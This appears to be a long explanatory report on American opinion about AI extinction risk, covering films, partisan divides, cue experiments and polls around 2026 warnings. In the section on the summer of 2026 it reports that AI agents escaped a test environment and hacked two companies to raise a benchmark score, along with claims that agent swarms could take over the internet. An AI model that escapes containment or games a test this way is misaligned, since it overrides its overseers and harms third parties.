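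*The Day After Tomorrow*, released in 2004, shows global warming shutting down an Atlantic ocean current and causing a sudden ice age. The grant summary for an American study of the film, listed in the research funding database Grantome, predicted that the film would measurably change how likely and how severe people thought climate change would be. The geographer Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a week before the film opened and again some weeks later. People who had seen it were more worried about global warming and more inclined to expect severe effects than those who had not, a finding highlighted in The State of SIE, a report on entertainment with social aims. However, people already worried about the climate may have been more likely to see the film.

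As with chatbots, a large effect on the people directly exposed may not show up in national opinion. The studies of both films measured opinion within weeks, so they don't show whether any effect on viewers lasted a year.

### Easier to dismiss as fantasy

Films may also make a real danger harder to take seriously. European research on *The Day After Tomorrow* supports this more than the American study does. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, found that British filmgoers became more concerned about climate change but thought extreme events less likely to result from it. German filmgoers considered climate change less probable after the film, but were more willing to act or to demand political action. A film can therefore make an audience more concerned about a danger and also lead them to think it less likely, so a poll that measured only one of these would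 misrepresent the film's effect.

Something similar could happen with AI. Vicsek and Pinter found that most students put the disasters they had seen in films one or two centuries away, and a few said that all the negativity had made them more positive about AI. They suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like film plots, but they did not test this by comparing reactions to the same warning with and without a reference to films. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 49% called the portrayal of AI in the *Terminator* films unrealistic and 35% realistic, but someone can find the films unrealistic and still worry about losing control of AI.

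In the Rethink Priorities survey of objections, few people gave fiction as their reason for rejecting the warnings. People may not mention a film that shaped their reaction, but dismissal of the warnings does not seem widespread. In the British survey, 30% thought the takeover story likely and 16% thought it unlikely.

### Recent documentaries

Documentaries are harder to dismiss as fantasy because real experts appear in them, but this also makes it hard to separate the film's effect from the effect of what the experts say. The most prominent recent example is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, in which the director, Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, interviews people who fear AI and people who promote it. It opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026, and Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced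 its wider release in September. The centre, whose founders appear in the film, treats it as a campaign tool. Its web page *The AI Doc* offers viewers a discussion guide and invites them to join a movement.

Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, accuse the film of spreading hype from both the pessimists and the promoters, and prefer *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary about the history of AI. Emily Bender gave interviews for both films. She objects to the film's content, but neither she nor the centre gives data on what viewers believed before and after watching it.

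No survey of either film's audience seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In June 2026, less than three months after *The AI Doc* opened, Pew's measure of general concern was almost the same as a year earlier. Pew did not ask respondents whether they had seen the film, and most of the film's potential audience could not yet stream it on Netflix.

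## Party and ideology: survey trends and cue experiments

Fiction explains little of what Americans think about AI. Party leaders might explain more, because voters take many of their opinions from them. By September 2026 the leaders were openly divided. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reports that President Trump was calling warnings about AI a "hoax", while James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, was calling for comprehensive federal rules. Zaller's model predicts that such a split will produce a gap between the parties' voters. The gap is wide on some questions and almost absent on others, and parts of it predate the leaders' split.

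### Who is more worried

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop 2025) reports that 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's 2023 survey, compared with 46% of Democrats. The gap had been about as wide in 2021, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. By June 2025 the gap had disappeared, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited. Pew's national figure barely moved between 2023 and 2025 because the Republican share fell nine points while the Democratic share rose five.

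On YouGov's question about AI ending the human race, concern rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives, even though Republicans have become more comfortable with AI in daily life. The YouGov comparison is by ideology, however, and the finding about comfort is by party. Many Democrats call themselves moderate, so comparing liberals with conservatives leaves out people in the middle and usually shows a wider gap than comparing parties.

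The gap was narrower when pollsters grouped people by how they had voted. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, 70% of 2024 Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. About two-thirds of all respondents did, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covers the same poll, but its headline overstates the result, since someone can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

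The parties differ more over how serious the danger is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious that month. A Republican who sees a moderate risk and a Democrat who sees a very serious one would give Politico the same answer but YouGov different ones.

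Most of this gap may be recent. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that age divided people more than party did, with 57% of those aged 18 to 25 and 44% of those over 65 giving that answer. The Clearer Thinking study of 403 Americans, from the same month, found no significant link between political alignment and overall concern. In February and March 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. These polls used different questions, so they cannot date the change exactly, but none found a gap as large as those of September 2026.

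The parties also worry about different things. When the same early-2026 survey asked about the effects of technology in general, Democrats were much more concerned than Republicans about the environment (75% against 39%), economic inequality (70% against 44%) and discrimination (70% against 44%), while Republicans were more concerned about moral values (75% against 63%). Cultural cognition theory predicts this kind of split. The gap on extinction was smaller than any of these, at nine points, perhaps because an uncontrolled AI can alarm both egalitarians and traditionalists.

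### AI companies

Americans' views of AI companies have divided more clearly by party. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of America's most visible brands, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The party gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year.

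The change at OpenAI probably has something to do with its chief executive, Sam Altman, who has appeared publicly alongside Trump. Anthropic's scores are harder to explain by its relationship with the president. In 2026 the company angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards that stop its technology being used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Yet the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of Anthropic was one point, when it should have been much larger if Republicans took their view of AI companies from Trump. Anthropic ranked fifteenth overall, while OpenAI ranked sixty-eighth. Perhaps few people had heard of the dispute, or perhaps some Republicans admired the company for it.

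Republicans also view AI itself more favourably than other voters do. In an April 2026 poll, Fox News (2026) found that 53% of Republican voters had a favourable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavourable one. Hostility among Democrats alone cannot explain the gap, because independents were at least as negative. Trump's enthusiasm is an obvious possible reason for Republicans' warmer views. If the affect heuristic holds, those warmer feelings would lead them to judge the danger as smaller, which would help explain why so few of them call the risks very serious.

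Gallup (2026) found that Republicans were still the most trusting political group on AI, but their trust had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any group.

### Rules for AI

Majorities of both parties want more AI regulation, but the size of the gap between them depends heavily on the question. The gap is largest in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), which asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute poll described in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* asked about reviewing advanced models, and the University of Maryland asked about AI that makes decisions about people. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters.

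| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| The government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release (Star-Telegram) | June 2026 | 76% | 64% |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | September 2026 | 80% | 73% |
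| Companies should tell the government, if asked, how they trained decision-making AI (University of Maryland) | 2025 or later | 76% | 77% |

The party gap is widest on the question that asks people to judge the government's record, which in early 2026 was the record of a Republican president. A Democrat who disliked Trump had a reason to say he had done too little, whatever they thought of AI. The other questions describe a rule or a priority, and the gap on them is much smaller. The University of Maryland also had people weigh arguments for and against disclosure, and a majority found the argument about government overreach convincing. Even so, Republicans and Democrats supported disclosure almost equally. Under cultural cognition theory, one would expect arguments from both sides to push the groups apart, although party is only a rough stand-in for the values that Kahan measures.

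Support for a rule also depends on who would enforce it. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Each party's supporters probably felt closer to the government they trusted more.

The public can therefore divide differently over fear of AI, liking for AI companies and support for rules. A Republican may admire OpenAI, doubt that AI will end humanity, and still want companies to pay if a chatbot harms a child. A Democrat may dislike OpenAI because of electricity bills and job losses without thinking about extinction at all. A politician will learn little about the other two attitudes from a poll that measures only one. For example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that 57% of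 Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed local data centres. This opposition probably has more to do with land, power and water than with anything AI might do.

### Whether leaders or voters moved first

The best evidence on timing comes from *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024), an automated survey that has asked 11 new Americans a day since April 2024 whether they support the further development of AI. It recruits them through Prolific, and the published results cover 8,551 people up to the end of May 2026. Average support rose until about April 2025 and then fell. Republicans and Democrats began with similar levels of support, but from December 2024 Republicans were consistently more supportive.

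Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress a month earlier. The new administration had not yet taken office, so its AI policies cannot have caused the change. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their own party runs the government that oversees it. That would also explain why Republicans were the more concerned party in 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president. But with 11 respondents a day, each party's monthly average is based on roughly 100 to 150 people, so the date of the crossover could be wrong by a few months. The data also cover only one change of president. If Jones is right, the party gap should reverse again when a Democrat wins the White House, even if nothing about AI has changed.

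Politicians had disagreed about regulation much earlier. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, before Trump returned to office. Republican local officials already supported government regulation of AI less than Democratic ones did, both in general and on specific measures such as bias checks on hiring software and rules for AI in sentencing. In those years, Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters. Voters evidently had not taken their general feelings about AI from their party's local officials, whose views on regulation most of them would never have heard.

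Republican voters seem to be resisting Trump on AI rules. The online poll of likely voters took place on 15 and 16 September 2026, the same week that ABC News reported his "hoax" remarks. It found that 77% of Republicans approved of his work as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, with another 42% not sure. While 42% of Republicans thought he put innovation first, only 18% put it first themselves. Another 30% could not say which he put first, so they may have little idea what his policy is. The poll may have come too early to measure the effect of his remarks, since a cue can only work on people who have received it.

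Republican politicians have also sent mixed signals. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted down a moratorium on state regulation of AI. By January 2026, Republicans had failed twice to attach a similar measure to other bills, and Trump had signed an executive order instead. Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that only 13% of Trump voters wanted AI to develop without government safeguards, and that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's attempt to override state laws. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying this idea" that no regulation is best. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, has called for slowing AI development and a one-year halt to new data centres in the state.

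Democratic campaigns on AI look more like a response to voters' concern than the source of it. Democrats' concern in Pew's surveys rose by 20 points between 2021 and 2025, before most of this campaigning. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both prominent on the left, support a pause in building data centres, according to The Verge. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, tested messages about AI and the cost of living in early 2026. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, objects that the poll was meant to find out what "increases support for Democrats", as its last slide put it. The complaint is fair if people read the poll as a neutral measure of opinion, but the poll also shows strategists looking for a fear that voters already have, as Zaller said politicians often do.

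Beliefs about who will gain and lose economically from AI could contribute to a partisan fight over it. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs. They used a statistical method to sort people into four groups by patterns in their answers, as Dolan (2026) explains in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. One group expects AI to help workers and cut prices, while another expects it to harm consumers and replace workers. Those who see a threat prefer policies that delay job losses, while optimists prefer retraining and education. These beliefs already follow party lines, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division. Their survey measured opinion only once, so it cannot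 show whether people's party shaped their beliefs about AI or a third factor, such as occupation, shaped both. It also concerned the economy, and somebody can expect AI to take jobs without expecting it to escape human control.

*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, a related Canadian study, compares 1,100 local politicians with 5,510 of their constituents and finds that the two groups hold systematically different theories of how AI will affect firms, consumers and workers. This suggests that politicians and voters may be forming their views independently, since their theories should have been more alike if either group had copied the other.

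### What happens when a politician takes a side

The cleanest way to test for party cues is to show everyone the same claim about AI, attributed to a Democrat, a Republican or no one, and compare their answers. None of the experiments below does this for the claim that AI could cause human extinction. The closest ones vary a politician's position on AI or the political message people read.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either nothing or one of three invented political statements about AI and automation. The optimistic statement promised growth and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one did both. Among people who read nothing, 64%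 wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Two parties whose voters started with the same views would end up about nine points apart if one party's voters heard only the pessimistic message and the other's only the optimistic one.

Battiston and colleagues also found signs that a political fight over AI might not divide people much. Participants could choose to support a real petition on Change.org. Those who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were about three points less willing to sign one, and the statements reduced support for the more extreme petitions. Pessimists reacted more to the optimistic statement, and optimists to the pessimistic one, which narrowed the gap between them. The results were similar in all three countries, despite their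 very different party systems. Battiston and colleagues think this may explain why politicians have been slow to campaign on AI.

This conclusion seems to contradict that of Borwein and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. The statements in the experiment came from no party, so readers had no party cue to follow. Voters might react differently if they heard the optimistic message from a president they admire or despise. About 43% of participants also said they would sign a petition but only about 3% did, so the petitions measured intentions better than action.

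*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, January 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American think tank. Many of the respondents lived in five strongly Republican states and Michigan. Each person considered a Democratic or a Republican candidate for their district who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, limit states' power to regulate AI, or speed up permits for power plants that supply data centres. People then said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

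Candidates of both parties gained support by backing liability, especially among their own party's voters. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who wanted to limit state regulation lost support, even among Republicans. They did not lose support in other states. The institute had campaigned against such limits, and people are poor at predicting what would change their vote. The experiment measured how candidates' positions affected their support, not whether voters adopted those positions, as a cue experiment would. Still, it shows that Republicans in the 17 states did not automatically accept a policy because a candidate of their party held it.

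The same survey showed people statements about AI without the speakers' names. Among those asked, 44% agreed with a passage from the Republican senator Josh Hawley saying that AI works against the working man, and 32% agreed with one from the investor Marc Andreessen saying that AI may be the best thing civilisation has created. Showing the names to half the sample would have directly tested how much these cues affected agreement.

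A party label can also change how people respond to a chatbot. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people in which a chatbot tried to correct a misconception they held. The chatbot was less persuasive when people were told beforehand that it had a partisan bias. If Americans come to associate particular companies with one party, they may also discount what those companies' systems tell them, including about AI. A further experiment, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (2026), was scheduled to run from 21 August to 1 November 2026. It measures donations and support for policies on inequality, retraining, discrimination and national security, so it will not show whether cues affect fear of extinction.

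Cue experiments on other subjects have given mixed results. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* describes a 2019 study in which Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told people Trump's position on a policy. His supporters moved towards that position whether it was liberal or conservative. Such experiments usually present a bare policy and a clear cue, but news is rarely so simple. For *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, Skytte (2025) took 70 real news articles about political proposals and made a second version of each without the party cues. The articles were shown to 12,177 Americans, and the cues had mostly modest effects on their opinions.

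One theory is that people use party cues as a shortcut, so cues should matter most when people know little about a policy. If so, they should strongly influence opinion on AI risk, which most people probably know little about. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) notes that the influence of cues varies dramatically between contexts and that earlier tests of this theory gave mixed results. A single article about an AI bill will probably move few people. Years of hearing Trump call the danger a hoax while his opponents call it urgent could have a larger effect, which no one-off experiment would detect.

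### How partisan AI has become

The main evidence that polarisation has begun is the liberal-conservative gap in fear of extinction. Conservatives were three points more worried than liberals in 2023, but by September 2026 liberals were 17 points more worried than conservatives. That change is too big to be chance, and the widening gap over OpenAI's reputation also suggests polarisation. But the change in fear of extinction came from liberals becoming more afraid, while conservatives' level of fear stayed the same. This differs from climate change, where many Republicans rejected the danger.

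On most questions the parties still lean the same way. In July 2026, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In May, when YouGov (2026) asked a similar question, the shares were 77% and 68%. A Quinnipiac University poll found in September that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which must include most supporters of each party.

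Voters do not clearly trust one party more than the other on AI. In an April Fox News poll, 51% of voters preferred the Democrats to handle it and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll that gave the Republicans a small lead. In the Annenberg survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have done a better job than Trump on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues on which the survey compared them, though the gap on immigration was only ten points wider. Because respondents were comparing two party leaders, their answers probably reflect loyalty to those leaders more than views on AI.

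American attitudes to vaccines show how a shared view of a risk can split along party lines. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) notes that the gap between the parties grew substantially during the 2010s, and that researchers still disagree about whether the cause was signals from leaders or differences in how each party's supporters handle information. Fear of AI has been a political issue for a much shorter time, and leaders had been publicly disagreeing about it for only weeks when pollsters conducted most of the September 2026 polls.

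## Before and after real events: public warnings and AI incidents

The politicians' quarrel over AI in September 2026 followed eight weeks of alarming news. OpenAI admitted that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that spread around the world, and the heads of three leading AI companies then called for a slowdown. In polls over the next few weeks, large majorities of Americans said they were worried about humanity's survival.

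The events may well have frightened people, but few pollsters had asked Americans about extinction earlier that summer, so high levels of concern in later polls do not show that concern rose. Among the questions that had also been asked before the events, answers to the one asked closest to them barely changed.

### The warnings of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, organised the March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's AI, left Google to speak freely about the danger. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence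 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which came out at the end of that month.

YouGov asked about the end of the human race before and after Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. Concern went from 46% in early April to 43% in November (YouGov, 2023). A three-point fall is about as large as sampling error alone could produce, so the polls show no lasting rise in concern after the statement. Concern might have risen in June and faded by November without appearing in any poll.

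The effect of the March letter is harder to judge, because YouGov first asked its question within two weeks of the letter's publication. If the letter frightened people, the April figure already reflected their fear, and the decline to 36% by the end of 2024 could be that fear fading. Pew's measure of general concern did jump between 2022 and 2023, but annual readings cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT's release.

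In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement with a more varied group of signatories. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Prince Harry and Meghan, the musician will.i.am, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Because the signatories included figures from both parties, few readers could treat the statement as a signal of one party's position. More than 100,000 members of the public later added their names, though people who seek out a petition mostly agree with it already.

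That month the Future of Life Institute (2025) also published a survey in which Americans named social media, traditional news and science communicators among their main sources of information about AI. News of a celebrity's signature can spread through the first two, but the survey measured opinion only once, so it cannot show whether opinion changed. Answers to the general questions that YouGov and Pew Research Center repeat barely changed between the summer of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Neither question mentions extinction, so the polls could have missed a small effect on fear of it.

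### The summer and September of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a mechanism that would let countries pause AI development together, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). It also disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). About a week later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked Washington to help plan a slowdown, according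 to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

The hack looks like the kind of event that Kasperson and colleagues expected to cause alarm out of proportion to its direct harm, because it suggested that worse might follow. But most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of it, so it could not have changed their minds, however much it worried politicians and the industry.

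Far more people heard about the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he left and accused both companies on X of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

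Others had resigned with similar warnings, but their posts drew far fewer views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put it at 142 million on 10 September. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several, so Lichtenberg goes too far in treating the total as 100 million accounts that endorse talk of an AI apocalypse. Still, the story spread well beyond X. The Daily Wire (2026) lists *Variety*, *TIME* and NBC News among the outlets that covered it, and Fox News interviewed Coxon.

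On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He wrote that a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Sam Altman and Musk said they agreed with him. The next day Trump told reporters that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that "won't happen".

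### What the polls asked, and what had been asked before

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, starting on the day of Trump's remarks. It asked them about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune, 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Landymore reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% or so presumably did not know.

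The first three groups add up to 63%, which some news reports rounded up to "about two-thirds". Politico itself wrote that 63% saw "a real possibility" of destruction, in a passage quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). These phrases all describe the same result. Many people choose "moderate" because it is the safe middle answer, and without the "moderate" group the figure drops to 37%.

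CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 25% were not very concerned or not concerned at all. When respondents had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

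Only some of these questions have an earlier reading in the same words.

| Question | September 2026 | Earlier reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 53% | 55% in March 2026 | down 2 points |
| AI will do more good than harm in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 34% | 34% in March 2026 | none |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 61% | 42% in 2023 | up 19 points |
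| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 44% | 45% in 2023 | down 1 point |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (The Express Tribune) | 63% | none known | unknown |
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% | none known | unknown |

Quinnipiac's question about daily life is the only one in the table with readings less than a year apart on either side of the events, and the change was within sampling error. But it is a poor test of the warnings' effect, because someone can come to fear extinction and still expect AI to help in daily life. YouGov's question is about the right subject, but its published comparison goes back to 2023. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, their 19-point rise would by itself add roughly five points to the national figure. That rise could have come at any time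 in the three years, and some of it probably came before June 2025, when national concern was already recovering.

The closest earlier match for the question behind the 73% is in a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. It found that 76% of American voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The two polls covered different populations and used different words, so the figures do not show that fear has fallen. But a question that asks only whether AI could be a threat was already drawing very high numbers three years before Coxon resigned, so the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 43% in June 2025 is probably due more to wording than to news.

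The nearest recent comparison for the 63% is The Argument's finding, from before the summer's events, that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The gap between the two figures is a poor measure of how much opinion changed, because someone who sees a moderate risk of a disaster doesn't usually think it likely, and in The Argument's poll that person would have counted among the unconcerned.

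A high level of concern about the pace of AI can be mistaken for a rise in concern. On 8 October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. In May, 71% had told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two pollsters recruit people differently, so the lower October figure is not good evidence of a fall. But a majority already held this view in May, so the September warnings should not be credited with creating the 64%.

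A real effect may also have been too small for polls of this size to detect. If a quarter of American adults took in Coxon's warning and it made one in ten of them newly concerned, the national figure would rise by 2.5 points, which is less than the margin of error of about three points on the difference between two polls of 2,000 people.

### What else was changing

Even with perfect before-and-after questions, other changes could explain a rise in concern during 2026. Fear for jobs was already widespread in May, when 65% of American adults in a CBS News (2026) poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Gallup's survey that month, reported by Semafor, only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good had by then risen eight points in a year, so attitudes were getting worse before OpenAI's agents escaped.

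Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, had become unpopular too. Lichtenberg cites three organisations that track opinion on them, and all three found that an even three-way split became majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said it was not a good thing to build them quickly, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. If people judge risks by the affect heuristic, anger about an electricity bill could make them more willing to believe that AI threatens humanity.

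Lichtenberg thinks this anger explains why Coxon's post spread when earlier ones did not, since Hinton resigned before data centres were a political issue and Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning. This is plausible, but with so few resignations to compare, anything else that changed between February and September could explain the difference equally well. By September the models were more capable, OpenAI had admitted to the hack, and a senior colleague was willing to back Coxon publicly.

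People were also hearing about AI because of the November midterm elections. Common Dreams (2026), a left-wing American news site, reported that data centres had come to dominate the campaign, and candidates who attacked them could also use the warnings from inside the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders did so within two days of Coxon's post. Some of the rise among liberals may therefore be a response to politicians they like. But YouGov also reported growing concern after a week of warnings in Britain, which had no national election that autumn. This suggests that American party politics is not the whole explanation.

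The volume of news could itself raise concern. Lichtenberg draws on the idea of an *availability cascade*, developed by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. This can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so a post's large audience is not evidence for or against its content. Chance may decide which of several similar posts spreads widely. If a cascade produced much of the concern in September, concern should drop when the coverage does, whereas concern caused by jobs or electricity prices should last as long as those problems do.

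Individual people also mix these sources. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press in October that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*. A pollster would record him as concerned but couldn't tell how much of his answer came from work, films or the previous month's news.

Gallup took its yearly reading in May and Pew in June, both just before the hack. Their 2027 surveys will give the first good measure of whether the events of 2026 changed the general mood for longer than a few weeks. The most useful step for tracking fear of extinction would be for YouGov to repeat its question every month.

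### Confession or marketing

A developer who warns that AI could kill everyone appears to be arguing against their own interest, and people tend to find that convincing. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than for weaker ones. A campaigner who has always disliked technology companies lacks this advantage. Developers also know things that critics do not. Axios points out that staff at the big companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and see early training data on future models months ahead.

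Coxon had both advantages and also gave up his job. But Leike and Sharma had given up theirs too, so quitting is not enough to make an insider's warning spread. Seniority does not explain why Coxon's warning spread either, because Hinton has a Nobel Prize and Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months.

The probability Hubinger gave is unlikely to have persuaded people by itself, because the median American in the AI Impacts poll already put the chance that AI would wipe out or disempower humanity at 11% before reading any argument. People may have been more shocked that someone responsible for safety gave such a figure and added that there was no plan. Axios suggests that people inside a laboratory can use "10% risk" as shorthand for great uncertainty, while everyone else hears it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety giving the same odds of a crash.

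Sceptics reply that the warnings are advertising. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) describes how investors may conclude that, if AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, only a few companies can build it safely, and then invest in them. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic planned to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and many people took the post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

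That explanation fits chief executives better than it fits Coxon, who had left the industry and was attacking his former employers. It also has to account for why executives would give warnings that may put off consumers. The same Axios article calls such talk a scary pitch to consumers and cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. An executive can believe a warning and also find it useful, so evidence of a commercial motive doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

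Most Americans do not accept the theory that AI leaders warn of human extinction as a form of marketing. In the Politico poll, about half thought that leaders who give these warnings believe them, and 26% thought the warnings were meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. The two results are compatible if many people think these leaders are honest about the danger but reckless for building AI anyway. Neither poll can show that believing the leaders were sincere made anyone fear AI, because people who already feared AI had reason to think the warnings sincere.

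## The historical record on genetically modified food

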